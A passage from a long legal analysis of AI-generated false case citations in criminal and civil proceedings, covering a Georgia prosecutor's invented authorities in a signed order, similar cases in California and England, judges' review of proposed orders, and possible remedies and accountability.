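The justices punished Leslie more harshly than Mahone's lawyer. They barred her from appearing before them for six months, although she said she had gone 22 years without discipline. They only admonished him and reminded him that he could be barred too, even though they had criticised his work in two other appeals in 2025. Her job may have counted against her, but the justices didn't say so. More likely, they were harsher because she had cited nonexistent cases that became part of a judge's order, while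 his main failings were missing arguments and careless writing.

The decision is weaker evidence against a special duty for prosecutors than it first appears. The justices didn't need to decide whether one existed, because the general rules already let them punish Leslie, and judges often avoid a disputed question when an easier one settles the matter. California's highest court was more explicit in a 2025 decision that the scholars quoted, writing that prosecutors must meet a higher standard than other attorneys because they exercise the state's sovereign power.

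People who work in criminal courts disagree about how to respond. Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit that represents Kjoller, says public defenders joined the scholars in urging an investigation. Its *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* reports that the California Public Defenders Association filed its own letter in his case. The National Law Review's *Prosecutors Urgently Need AI Expertise, Guidance, and Tools* (2026), written from inside the profession, blames prosecutors who sought shortcuts but treats the problem mainly as a lack of training and suitable software. Both views could be right, since better training might prevent future false citations but wouldn't reveal how many are already in old briefs.

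The best argument for a stricter rule is that prosecutors have no client to whom they owe a win, and many of the people they oppose can't easily check their work. That supports a heavier penalty for the same violation more clearly than it supports a separate constitutional wrong. Georgia could also amend Rule 3.8 to require prosecutors to verify the authority they cite, which would remove the need to prove that they knew it was false. Until then, the State Bar would have to decide whether the comment's reference to "procedural justice" covers Leslie's conduct, if it considers Rule 3.8 at all in handling Mosley's grievance.

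## Whether judges catch false citations before they sign

A false citation does most of its harm after a judge accepts it. Chief Justice Peterson thought the risk was small as long as judges read the cases lawyers cite. Reading them matters most with proposed orders, because a judge who signs one adopts the lawyer's citations along with the result.

### Why judges let the winning side write

Trial judges rule on many motions, and having a lawyer draft the order spares them a lot of writing. The lawyers know the record, and the winning lawyer has already argued for the result the judge has chosen. An order on a motion for new trial may also have to summarise a trial from years earlier. Judges save the most time when they don't repeat the lawyer's research, but that is also when they are most likely to miss a false citation.

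A comment to *Rule 2.9* of the Georgia Code of Judicial Conduct allows a judge to ask one party for proposed findings of fact and conclusions of law if the other parties know about the request and can respond to the draft. The Georgia Judicial Qualifications Commission's *Opinion 100* describes two acceptable methods. The judge can ask both sides for drafts, or can decide every question, announce the decision to all the lawyers, and then ask the winning lawyer to write it up and send the other side a copy. The judge may not discuss the draft privately with the winning lawyer.

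These conditions protect the losing side's chance to object, but they don't require anyone to look up the citations. Fleischman, Payne's lawyer, had two weeks to object to Leslie's draft and didn't notice the false citation to *Harbuck*.

In two Georgia appeals from 2007, parties who had lost in the trial court objected that the judge had used the other side's draft, and neither objection succeeded. In *Cuyler v. Allstate*, collected in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), Cuyler objected that the trial judge had asked the insurance company's lawyer to write the order against him. The appeals court presumed that the trial court had acted properly, and Cuyler, who had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, couldn't show otherwise. In *Woodyard v. Jones*, Judge Blackburn (2007) upheld a judgment about an easement even though the trial court had adopted the winner's proposed order as its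 own.

### What appeals courts look for

The leading federal decision on copied findings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985). A woman sued a North Carolina city for sex discrimination after it hired a man instead of her as recreation director. After the trial, the judge issued a memorandum announcing that she had won and outlining the reasons, then asked her lawyer to draft more detailed findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge's final version differed from it considerably. A federal appeals court still scrutinized the findings more closely because her lawyer had drafted them, and it ruled for the city.

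The Supreme Court reversed that decision. In the passage that LLRX reproduces, the justices criticised judges who copy findings word for word and warned that a lawyer who already knows the result may exaggerate. But they treated even copied findings as the judge's own, which an appeals court may overturn only if they are clearly erroneous, meaning that all the evidence leaves the court firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake.

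That protection applies to facts. Appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves, so *Harbuck* would not have bound the Georgia Supreme Court even if nobody had discovered it was invented. But a proposed order usually contains both fact and law. When a judge signs one without much checking, the lawyer's account of the facts gains a protection on appeal that it didn't have in the lawyer's brief.

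Some courts are stricter about copied reasoning than about copied facts. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to condone a judge's near-verbatim use of one side's proposed opinion. The court wrote that an opinion is supposed to prove to the parties that the judge "actively wrestled with their claims and arguments." Leslie's draft quoted earlier cases and drew conclusions about *Strickland*, so it was much more like an opinion than a list of facts.

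Most of the decisions that LLRX collected depend on whether the judge exercised independent judgment, and appeals courts often look for signs of it in the text of the ruling. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), a trial judge had copied about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its typographical errors. The ruling also cited numbered "Facts" that appeared only in a separate document the judge had not adopted. But the winner could point to about 94 changes, which convinced the appeals court that the judge had at least read the brief. Bendix, which had lost at trial, still won its appeal because the findings that resulted from the copying were inadequate.

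Judge Scott's order would easily pass that test. By Leslie's count, the court revised more than 20 pages of it, yet at least eleven false authorities remained. A judge can read a draft closely and improve its wording without opening any of the cases it cites. Looking for signs of editing helps an appeals court identify drafts that a judge never read, but it doesn't show whether the judge checked the citations.

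### A Georgia judge who changed nothing

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010) concerned a Georgia order that the judge had not edited. Lawrence Jefferson was on death row for killing a co-worker. A car had run over his head when he was two, and before the trial a psychologist named Gary Dudley recommended testing him for brain damage. Jefferson's lawyers never arranged the tests. They later testified that Dudley had told them further investigation might be a waste of time, but Dudley swore that he had not said this.

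A state judge had to decide whom to believe. According to Jefferson, the judge privately asked the State's lawyers to write the court's opinion without telling the defence, and the State did not dispute this before the U.S. Supreme Court. The State's lawyers wrote that Jefferson's trial lawyers were credible and had investigated reasonably. They also described statements by a witness who had never testified. The judge adopted the draft word for word in October 1992. In 1993, the Georgia Supreme Court acknowledged the problem with the witness but upheld the ruling.

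When the case reached the federal courts, an appeals court considered itself bound by the findings in that order. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeals court had not considered whether the way the state judge produced the findings made them unreliable. The Court did not forbid judges from adopting a party's draft verbatim, but it listed three circumstances in which it had never decided whether doing so was lawful: the judge asks one side privately for the draft, the other side has no chance to criticise it or offer its own, or the findings contain signs that the judge may not have read them. A federal court in Georgia vacated Jefferson's death sentence in April 2017, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *After Remand from U.S. Supreme Court* (2025). The state judge had signed the draft more than 24 years earlier.

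The witness who never testified is a close parallel to *Harbuck*, although no AI was involved. But a judge who had presided over Jefferson's hearing should have noticed that error by reading the draft, whereas Judge Scott could not have told from the draft alone that *Harbuck* was invented. Payne's lawyers also received the draft and could have responded, so her case doesn't clearly fit any of the three circumstances the justices listed.

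### The divorce order in *Shahid v. Esaam*

Ten months before the Payne decision, Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, dealt with a signed Georgia order that cited nonexistent cases. Sufyan Esaam had filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, through a published notice instead of having papers delivered to her. The court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas after the couple separated and that Esaam had not made a reasonable effort to find her.

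Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request in a filing that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court held a hearing and denied the request. Its order cited two of the seven cases, and looking up either one would have exposed the problem.

The order stated that Lynch had prepared it. Watkins did not determine "who (or what)" had inserted the cases, because the Court of Appeals reviews legal errors and does not take evidence on disputed facts.

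Shahid pointed out the two invented cases when she applied for permission to appeal and again in her brief, where she argued that the order was void on its face. Lynch did not respond to that point, and 11 of the 15 case citations in her own brief were false. Seven of those 11 cases do not exist, and the other four are real but have nothing to do with the points she cited them for. Lynch cited one of the nonexistent cases to support a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees for the appeal, although Georgia courts had ruled for decades that the statute she relied on does not cover appeals.

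The three judges ordered Lynch to pay Shahid a $2,500 penalty for the brief Lynch had filed in their court. The penalty therefore did not cover her part in the trial court's order.

They also vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. Shahid, like Cuyler, had not supplied a transcript, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins wrote that Shahid had rebutted the presumption by showing that both cases in the order did not exist. The judges said this defect, obvious on the face of the order, prevented them from meaningfully reviewing the ruling.

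This gives appeals courts a reason to cancel an order over its citations without first deciding whether the result was wrong. That reason applies better to invented cases than to misattributed ones like *Hamm*, which look sound to someone reading only the order.

### What the warning changed

The false citations in Payne's case got from a lawyer's brief into a signed order in almost the same way, and in both cases the lawyer filed more false citations on appeal.

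The two appeals courts ordered different remedies. Watkins required a new hearing but did not stop the trial judge from asking a lawyer to draft the next order. Land barred both sides from writing the new order in Payne's case and did not require a hearing. The Georgia Supreme Court did not cite *Shahid*, even though it would have supported cancelling Judge Scott's order.

Watkins issued the *Shahid* opinion on June 30, 2025. Leslie sent her proposed order two months later, and Judge Scott signed it about ten weeks after the opinion. Despite this published warning about nonexistent cases in a signed order, another Georgia judge signed an order citing such cases that summer. It's unclear whether Leslie, Fleischman or Judge Scott had read the opinion.

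Watkins's opinion dealt mainly with lawyers' responsibilities and did not tell trial judges how to handle proposed orders. The higher maximum penalty that followed applies to lawyers' appellate filings, not to orders trial judges sign. Nothing in Judge Schwall's July 2025 certification order ties it to *Shahid*, and Land did not advise trial judges until May 2026.

*Shahid* may still have led some judges to catch false citations. A judge who read it, looked up the cases in a draft and struck out a false one would have no reason to publish an opinion about it, so the warning's failure in Payne's case doesn't show how often it worked elsewhere.

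### How often judges sign a draft unchanged

The most detailed numbers come from death-penalty cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) examined cases in which prisoners sentenced to death since 1995 or earlier had challenged their convictions or sentences in state court. Many claimed, as Payne does, that their trial lawyers had failed them. In Texas, the trial judge makes findings and recommends a result, and the state's highest criminal court decides.

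Steiker and colleagues had complete records for 191 sets of findings in contested cases. They compared what prosecutors had proposed with what judges signed.

| What the judge did | Sets of findings |
|---|---|
| Signed the prosecutors' document without changing its heading | 167 |
| Adopted all the prosecutors' findings word for word, with cosmetic changes such as a new title | 16 |
| Recommended denying relief and wrote original findings | 2 |
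| Recommended relief for the prisoner | 6 |

Judges adopted everything the prosecutors proposed in 183 of the 191 sets of findings, or 96 percent. Of the 40 judges with complete records, 34 had never rejected a proposed finding.

High adoption rates do not prove that the judges weren't reading, since a judge who agreed with the State could reasonably sign an accurate draft. The timing is harder to explain. One judge adopted 169 findings and conclusions on the day prosecutors filed them, in a case whose record included a four-day hearing. Another judge signed the findings six days before prosecutors filed their proposal with the clerk, so they had presumably given the judge a copy. A third judge wrote "I think I've previously signed this" on the document. Steiker and colleagues also found misspellings and numbering mistakes that judges had left uncorrected.

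In Ray Freeney's case, the judge signed the State's supplementary findings 13 days before the deadline and before Freeney had submitted his own. The U.S. Supreme Court declined without comment to review the case in May 2019, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Entries tagged with “Rubberstamping”*. The Court therefore did not settle whether a judge may adopt one side's findings without letting the other side respond, one of the questions it had left open in *Jefferson*.

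Earlier research by the Texas Defender Service, which works on death-penalty defence, suggests that Harris County was not unique. In 2002 the group reported that judges across Texas had adopted all the prosecutors' findings in about 90 percent of the cases it examined. It also found live hearings in 55 of 251 petitions (22 percent), while Steiker and colleagues could confirm hearings in only 25 of their 191 sets (13 percent). Both studies came from critics of the Texas system, but anyone can check the adoption figures by comparing the proposed documents with the signed ones.

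These figures are a poor guide to how Georgia judges handle ordinary motions. Steiker and colleagues chose Harris County partly because its courts already had a reputation for lax fact-finding. The drafts were also unusually long, often with more than a hundred findings, and the Texas judges knew that a higher court would make the final decision. A Georgia trial judge decides a motion for new trial personally, and Payne at least had a hearing. An order on a routine motion is usually much shorter and quicker to check, though it attracts less attention from appeal lawyers and reporters.

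Steiker and colleagues counted copied findings, most of which could have been accurate, and didn't measure false citations either. Their numbers are still a strong reason not to assume that judges check more carefully when the stakes are high. If judges sign the State's document unchanged in cases that can end in an execution, the seriousness of a murder case doesn't guarantee that someone has looked up the cited authorities.

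### When the judge's own staff make the error

Land's ban on lawyers drafting the new Payne order removes one source of false citations, but judges' staff use AI too. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations and misstated outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had named people who were not parties to the case in an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education.

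Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. In each case the draft had gone out before the usual review. Neals then put his chambers' AI policy in writing. Wingate began requiring a second, independent review of every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Even after these changes, a federal appeals court reassigned Wingate's Mississippi case in October 2026.

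Printing the cited cases is a simple precaution that would have worked for much of Leslie's draft, because a nonexistent case like *Harbuck* can't be printed. It would also have given Judge Scott the real *Manzano* opinion, though someone would still have had to compare it with the draft to find that the quotation isn't in it. A trial judge could ask the lawyer who submits a proposed order to attach the cases, so most of the extra work would fall to the side that benefits from the draft.

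### What appeals can and cannot catch

The false citations in both Georgia orders came to light on appeal, and the appeals courts cancelled the orders. Someone who shares Peterson's view could fairly say that the courts corrected themselves. In Payne's case, the justices apparently did so unprompted.

The Georgia Supreme Court wrote, however, that it had devoted "significant time and resources" to discovering the misconduct and deciding how to respond. Its first check was also incomplete. The judges were experienced and already suspicious, but their March 20 list left out *Bryant* and *Hamm*. One of those cases didn't exist, and the other was misattributed.

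Shahid had no automatic right to appeal, and if the Court of Appeals had refused her application, the order citing two invented cases would have stood. Other losing parties never apply, because they can't afford to or because a lawyer tells them the ruling looks well supported, advice that a false citation can make more likely.

Nobody knows how many such orders exist. The known ones were found because a party or a judge looked up the citations, so they can't show how often judges sign orders with false citations. Two Georgia orders in about a year could mean that the problem is rare or that few people check. Researchers could get a much better estimate by checking every case cited in a random sample of signed orders.

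## Whether false citations change outcomes and what a defendant is owed

Judge Scott might have denied Payne a new trial even if the ruling had cited only real cases. Perhaps Payne should still get a remedy, because a defendant may deserve a ruling based on real law even if she is going to lose.

### Harmless error

An appeals court that finds an error at trial usually asks whether it affected the verdict. If it did not, the court calls it harmless error and lets the conviction stand. When the error violated the federal Constitution, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chapman v. California* (1967) requires the prosecution to show beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the verdict. For ordinary errors, Georgia courts ask whether it is highly probable that the error did not contribute to the verdict.

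Leslie's false citations cannot have misled the jury, because she filed the first of them long after the verdict. A false citation filed before or during a trial can influence jurors indirectly, by leading the judge to admit some evidence or leave out an instruction. If Payne wins a new trial, it will be because of what happened at the first trial.

The order denying her motion is harder to assess, because it contained the false citations when Judge Scott signed it. A court would have to remove them and see what was left to test their effect. Removing *Reynolds* would change nothing, because Leslie cited it only for the *Strickland* test. The loss of the three invented quotations about the justification instruction would matter more, because the two sides disagreed on that point.

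Appeals courts can often avoid this exercise. In Georgia, they may uphold a correct ruling even if the trial judge gave a wrong reason for it. The court could have used that rule to decide whether the evidence entitled Payne to an instruction, a legal question, but not whether Tucker, her trial lawyer, had left the instructions out on purpose.

The U.S. Supreme Court calls a few kinds of error "structural" and usually reverses without proof that they changed the verdict. In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), it gave three reasons for treating an error this way. The right violated may protect an interest other than an accurate verdict, as a defendant's right to represent himself does. The error's effects may be too hard to measure, or the error may be one that always makes a trial unfair.

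The first two reasons fit false citations in a signed order fairly well. A defendant has an interest in a judge applying the actual law whatever the result, and nobody can measure how much an invented quotation influenced a judge. But the category is small and mostly concerns trials, so applying it to a ruling made after the verdict would extend it considerably. The Georgia Supreme Court gave Payne a new order without extending the category.

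### What a court can do for the defendant

Suspending or fining a lawyer does little for the defendant directly. The remedies below affect the case itself and are listed from weakest to strongest. The tests vary between states, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Remedy | What happens | What the defendant would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The lawyer withdraws or replaces the citation | The citation is false |
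| Striking the brief | The court disregards the whole filing | The filing broke the court's rules badly enough that a correction won't do |
| New order | The judge rules again on the same request | The order itself contains false authority, and in some courts that this affected the ruling |
| Different judge | Another judge makes the ruling | A reasonable person could doubt the first judge's impartiality |
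| Removal of the prosecutor or office | Another prosecutor takes over | A conflict of interest, or misconduct that threatens fair treatment |
| New trial | The court sets the verdict aside | An error affected the verdict, or was so basic that the court presumes harm |
| Dismissal | The prosecution ends | Usually extreme misconduct that harmed the defence in a way no lesser remedy can repair |

Even if the judge struck everything Leslie had written, Payne would still have to prove her claims, because she is the one asking for a new trial.

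Signing an order with false citations is not normally enough to disqualify a judge, because judges often reconsider their own mistakes. A private conversation with one side about the merits would be a stronger reason for disqualification, which is partly why Mosley's apology to the trial court mattered to Payne's lawyers.

Georgia courts have generally removed prosecutors for conflicts of interest or for misconduct in presenting a case. In December 2024 the state's Court of Appeals removed Fulton County's district attorney, Fani Willis, and her whole office from the election case against Donald Trump because her romantic relationship with a lawyer she had hired for the case created an appearance of impropriety. Carelessness with citations gives a prosecutor no comparable personal stake in a conviction. The argument for removing Leslie alone is stronger, because she now has a reason to want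 the courts to find that her errors made no difference, and removing her would burden the State very little.

A California appeals court agreed that dismissal was warranted in *People v. Velasco-Palacios* (2015), where a prosecutor had deliberately added a fabricated confession to the translated transcript of a defendant's police interview and given the transcript to the defence during plea negotiations. The court agreed that this misconduct had prejudiced the defendant's constitutional rights. No court has found that Leslie did anything comparable.

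### The case for and against Payne's remedy

The Georgia Supreme Court gave Payne a new order, which is near the middle of the range of possible remedies. The justices neither required her to show that the false citations had changed the result nor considered whether they had. They wrote instead that the number of inaccurate citations raised a serious concern for "the integrity of these proceedings".

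There are good reasons to require a new order. An appeals court reviews a judge's reasons, and some of the reasons in this order were fake. The justices also had no reliable way to tell which findings reflected Judge Scott's own view of the evidence and which she had simply left in from Leslie's draft. A new order is much less of a burden than a new trial, because no witness has to testify again and Herring's family doesn't have to sit through the evidence a second time.

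It also takes away something the State had won. If the justices had upheld the order because the result was probably right, the lawyer might have been punished, but the State would have kept its ruling. A prosecutor who expected to win would then have little to lose in the case itself by citing invented authority.

The main objection to the remedy is that it delays Payne's case. The justices had already read the briefs and heard argument, and they could have answered the legal questions themselves. If they had found that no evidence supported either instruction, she would have had most of her answer in May 2026. If they had found that the instructions were available and that their absence probably affected the verdict, she might now be waiting for a second trial. Seven months later, she still appears to have no ruling. The delay has also given the State time to rebuild its argument with real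 cases.

A deadline would have answered much of this objection. The justices could have given the trial judge 60 days to issue a new order and then heard the appeal without starting again. A new order seems the best remedy on the question of Tucker's tactics, which depends on a trial judge's view of the testimony. The delay is harder to justify on the legal questions.

### Four prosecutions in Nevada County, California

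The closest American comparison is Nevada County, a small county in the Sierra Nevada foothills, where prosecutors filed six briefs with false citations in four felony cases between August and November 2025. The most detailed account is *Petitioner’s Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, by Santina, White and colleagues (2026). They represent one of the defendants, Kyle Kjoller, so they are not neutral. But they attach many of the prosecutors' own filings, and the district attorney's office has admitted significant errors in all four cases.

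| Defendant | What he asked for | What prosecutors filed | Who found the errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalen Turner | Exclusion of evidence in a drug case | One brief with nonexistent quotations from four cases | The trial judge, August 28, 2025 | Prosecutors withdrew the brief that day; no reported result |
| Kyle Kjoller | Release from jail before trial | One brief citing three nonexistent cases | His lawyers, September 17, 2025 | New bail hearing in October 2025; later convicted |
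| Taylor McGrath | Treatment instead of prosecution, then dismissal | Two briefs, the second an incomplete correction | Defence lawyers, October 30, 2025 | Request undecided in March 2026; no reported result |
| Alvin Mosley | Treatment instead of prosecution | Two briefs with nearly the same errors as McGrath's | Defence lawyers, November 12, 2025 | Full correction in January 2026; no reported result |

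(Alvin Mosley shares a surname with Clayton County's district attorney, but his case has nothing to do with hers.)

Deputy district attorney Amelia Vogt filed the brief in Turner's case, and her colleague Madison Maxwell filed the other five. Maxwell's first brief in McGrath's case cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions. By the defence's count, only one existed and was cited accurately throughout. Some references in her Kjoller brief led to real but irrelevant decisions, including one about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon and another about a scooter company's contract. Maxwell had sworn under penalty of perjury that she had read that brief and that its contents were true.

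The Kjoller brief didn't win the State anything. Prosecutors filed it on September 4 to defend an order that had denied him bail. On September 29 the appeals court said it was considering overturning that order, which the trial court could avoid by holding a new hearing and giving its reasons. The trial court complied, and the appeals court dismissed Kjoller's petition as moot on October 20. He got his hearing because the original judge had not properly explained the denial of bail, not because of the false citations. Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* reports that he was later convicted on several felony firearms charges. The brief offers no obvious reason to overturn that conviction, because a jury could not have seen a brief about bail.

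The defense sought stronger remedies in McGrath's case. Prosecutors accused McGrath of felony child abuse, saying his two-year-old son had been poisoned by fentanyl. By November 2025 he had been in custody for 11 months. He asked for mental health diversion, which lets a judge pause a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. When the false citations came out, his lawyer asked the judge to grant diversion because of the accumulated errors, dismiss the case, or order some other remedy.

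Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, replied that dismissal required prejudice and that McGrath had suffered none. She accepted that prosecutors must act as "ministers of justice", but argued that this duty made harm to the defendant the most important question. Stuart wrote that Maxwell had corrected the citations in court on November 6, before the judge ruled on diversion. She also accused McGrath's lawyer of making citation errors.

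Stuart was probably right about dismissal. No judge had relied on the brief to rule against McGrath, and nobody had shown the kind of deliberate fabrication that ended the Velasco-Palacios prosecution. But she was wrong that the errors had been corrected. The amended brief of November 13 still cited real cases for points they did not support, and prosecutors did not fix everything until January 5, 2026. Even correction, the weakest remedy on the list, therefore works only if someone checks it.

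Stuart's argument also left out the harm of delay to McGrath. On November 6 the judge ordered briefs on the citation dispute and postponed the diversion hearing to December 11. On March 20, 2026, prosecutors were still asking the judge to move on to the merits. McGrath's own request for dismissal probably added to the delay, and there may have been other causes. But a test based only on the eventual ruling would treat months of waiting as harmless, even when the person waiting is in jail.

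None of the six briefs whose errors were caught is known to have won the State a ruling. If a false citation did help decide a case in Nevada County, it is more likely to be in a brief that nobody has challenged. Stuart wrote that the errors in the McGrath and Alvin Mosley cases came from a shared template, and Maxwell told the judge that she had copied one false citation from another brief. By late March 2026 the office had not identified that brief to the defence. It said an audit of 18 months of filings had found only minor problems elsewhere, but it had not given the court or Kjoller's lawyers the briefs it reviewed or explained how it had judged them.

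### The investigation

Kjoller's lawyers twice asked the appeals court to consider sanctions, and it refused both times. The first refusal came two days after they filed their motion. For months, the office denied that AI had caused the errors in three of the four cases. Maxwell told one of the lawyers that she had mixed up cases open in different browser tabs, and she told the judge in McGrath's case that she had put quotation marks around text she meant to italicise.

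On January 14, the California Supreme Court (2026) directed the appeals court to cancel its second refusal and order the district attorney to explain why he should not face sanctions. It added that the appeals court could appoint a referee to take evidence and make findings, since appeals courts are not set up to hear witnesses. Six weeks later, the district attorney's office conceded that the Kjoller brief had "all the markings" of AI errors.

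In August, Maxwell said in a sworn declaration that she had used AI to edit documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases. According to Johnson, Maxwell could not say with certainty which errors came from AI, her own drafting or an illness. Johnson also reported that the appeals court had appointed a judge to investigate, while Civil Rights Corps says only that the court announced it intended to appoint a referee. As of December 5, 2026, no outlet had reported any findings or sanctions.

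The investigation could produce the missing evidence on whether false citations changed outcomes. Johnson wrote that the state Supreme Court wanted the appeals court to consider whether the misconduct had affected cases, but the order itself refers only to findings on "certain specified questions". If the referee obtains the audited briefs and compares them with the rulings that followed, the courts could learn whether judges had relied on false citations. If the questions cover only what Maxwell and her supervisors knew, the answers will help decide who deserves punishment but won't help defendants in cases nobody has checked.

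### A child's prosecution in England

The judges in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin) asked whether a nonexistent case had made a difference. They were reviewing a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. Police arrested the boy, whom the court called LYC, in April 2024 over an alleged offence when he was 11. He was 14 when the court gave judgment.

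The CPS decided to charge the boy in October 2025, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. On April 21, 2026, senior prosecutor Ravinder Dhillon decided to continue the prosecution, and a more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. Dhillon's written record referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), which quotes the judgment. The boy's lawyers received the record on October 7, less than two weeks before the hearing, and found that the case does not exist.

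Dhillon said that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 case in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that Parliament had abolished a defence for children aged 10 to 13 who did not know that what they did was seriously wrong. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal points Dhillon had drawn from the invented case were not in *R v JTB* either, and were wrong in law. If they were right, she had made both kinds of error, first citing a nonexistent case and then attributing to a real one points it did not contain.

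Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall called the explanation "unsatisfactory" and asked whether it mattered to the outcome of the boy's challenge. "Our firm answer is no," they wrote. They refused to let his lawyers add the false citation as a ground, rejected the rest of the challenge and left the prosecution in place. This is consistent with the general rule in English law that judges reviewing an official decision must usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error.

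The result can be defended. Dhillon was deciding whether to continue a prosecution, not whether to convict, and the boy could still contest the charge in the youth court. English courts also rarely overturn decisions to prosecute. Sending this one back might only have led the CPS to reach the same conclusion with a cleaner record.

The judges decided that the error did not affect the legal challenge, but nobody tested what Dhillon would have decided if she had looked up the law properly. Payne got a new ruling without anyone asking the same question about Judge Scott. The boy did not get a new decision, although the invented case was in the official reasons for prosecuting him.

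According to Bot Mutiny, the judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian reported that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, and the CPS said the error arose from internet research. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) noted that the CPS had cited a fictitious case before, and LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) had reported in July that CPS lawyers cited two fake cases to the High Court. The Guardian counted one earlier CPS case, an extradition involving two Romanians, and the other two reports may refer to it.

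### Which courts asked about the result

The English judges considered whether the false citation affected the outcome. The Georgia Supreme Court, and the Georgia Court of Appeals in the *Shahid* divorce case, each vacated an order because it contained false citations, without considering whether they affected the outcome.

The most likely explanation is where the false citations appeared. In the Georgia cases, a judge had signed orders containing them, so they had become part of the court's reasons. In LYC's case, they were in a prosecutor's record, and the judges could examine the law for themselves. If this explains the different outcomes, a defendant has a much better chance of a remedy after a judge adopts a false citation than before. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only three cases from two legal systems, and the differences between reviewing a judge's order and reviewing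 a decision to prosecute may explain it just as well.

California's courts have also acted to protect the process by pursuing the lawyers. By the time the state's Supreme Court revived the sanctions request, Kjoller had already had his new bail hearing, so the inquiry could no longer change the ruling he had challenged. Santina and colleagues asked for sanctions to deter other prosecutors and to pay for the work of uncovering the errors. They compared the case with *United States v. Hayes* (2025), in which a defence lawyer cited a nonexistent case and called it an inadvertent error. A federal court in Sacramento fined him, referred him to the state bar and sent its order to every judge in the district.

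Prosecutors have a fair reason to prefer the English question. A defendant whose motion was bound to fail shouldn't get a new trial or go free because the State's lawyer was careless, and victims have an interest in the case. But this is an argument against the strongest remedies. A correction or a new order gives the defendant no unearned advantage, so there is much less reason to demand proof that the result would have changed. These milder remedies may cause delay, which a court can limit by setting a date for the new ruling.

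## Who should answer: the lawyer, the office or the judge

A new order may help Payne, but it doesn't settle who was to blame for the old one. Leslie put the false citations into her briefs and the draft order, District Attorney Tasha Mosley's name was also on the briefs, and Judge Scott signed the order. The justices all agreed to suspend Leslie but disagreed about how to treat her office, and they imposed no penalty on the judge.

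### Why the justices split over the office

Justice Land's majority opinion admonished both Leslie and the Clayton County District Attorney's Office for the same failure to verify citations. The only reason he gave for including the office was that Leslie had filed the documents on its behalf. On this view, an office answers for whatever its lawyers file, even if their supervisors did nothing wrong. Land did not find that Mosley or any other supervisor had been careless.

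Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, dissented on this point alone. She accepted that Mosley's name was on the briefs and that Mosley "ultimately bears responsibility" for her staff. But she wrote that a district attorney must be able to trust her staff to work ethically and professionally, and that every assistant district attorney takes an oath to do so. Mosley had also apologised to the justices, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. LaGrua had no reason to doubt any of this, thought it "more than sufficient under the circumstances", and wrote that she would "vehemently decline" to admonish Mosley.

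The two opinions differ on whom the majority admonished. LaGrua wrote throughout that it was "the elected District Attorney". Land replied in a footnote that the majority had admonished her office, not Mosley individually. The distinction matters somewhat legally, because the State Bar licenses individual lawyers, so a rebuke to the office shouldn't count as discipline against Mosley. It matters less to the public, because voters elected Mosley to run the office.

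Land also wrote that LaGrua's emphasis on Mosley's election puzzled him, because every Georgia district attorney is elected and has the same obligations to the courts. LaGrua did not explain why the election mattered. She may have thought that voters should judge how Mosley runs her office, though few voters read appellate briefs.

Land never answered LaGrua's main argument, that Mosley had already done enough. He acknowledged her letter and its promises but didn't explain why the office still deserved a rebuke. A district attorney who quickly admits a problem and acts on it arguably deserves better treatment than one who denies it. In Nevada County, California, prosecutors spent months denying that AI had caused most of their errors. If both responses bring the same rebuke, prosecutors have less reason to be open about their errors.

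The majority still has the better argument about the office. Leslie put false citations into five documents between May and December 2025, and there is no sign that anyone in the office caught one. Mosley could not have read every brief herself, and trust might explain one bad filing, but it is a less convincing explanation for five. She took corrective measures only after the justices had found the problem. An admonishment also carries no further penalty, so the majority could hardly have been milder without leaving the office out.

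### Mosley's letter

Mosley's letter of March 27 has only four paragraphs, though LaGrua called it "lengthy". Mosley wrote that in almost 30 years as a lawyer and 17 as an elected official she had never imagined having to apologise to the court. She accepted that the filings made after Payne's trial fell below her office's standards. She listed the measures against Leslie, from the State Bar grievance to the loss of privileges, and ended the list with "etc.", so there may have been more.

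Mosley wrote that she had already taken these measures, but FOX 5 Atlanta's *Clayton prosecutor punished for using AI in court filings, citing fake cases* describes them as discipline Leslie could face. The report also says that Leslie broke the office's ethical standards by relying on AI, which isn't quite what Mosley wrote. Mosley quoted an office policy that prohibits dishonest and disgraceful conduct, and added that her staff must be honest "even when mistakes have been made". She then wrote that she had watched a member of her team violate these standards on March 18.

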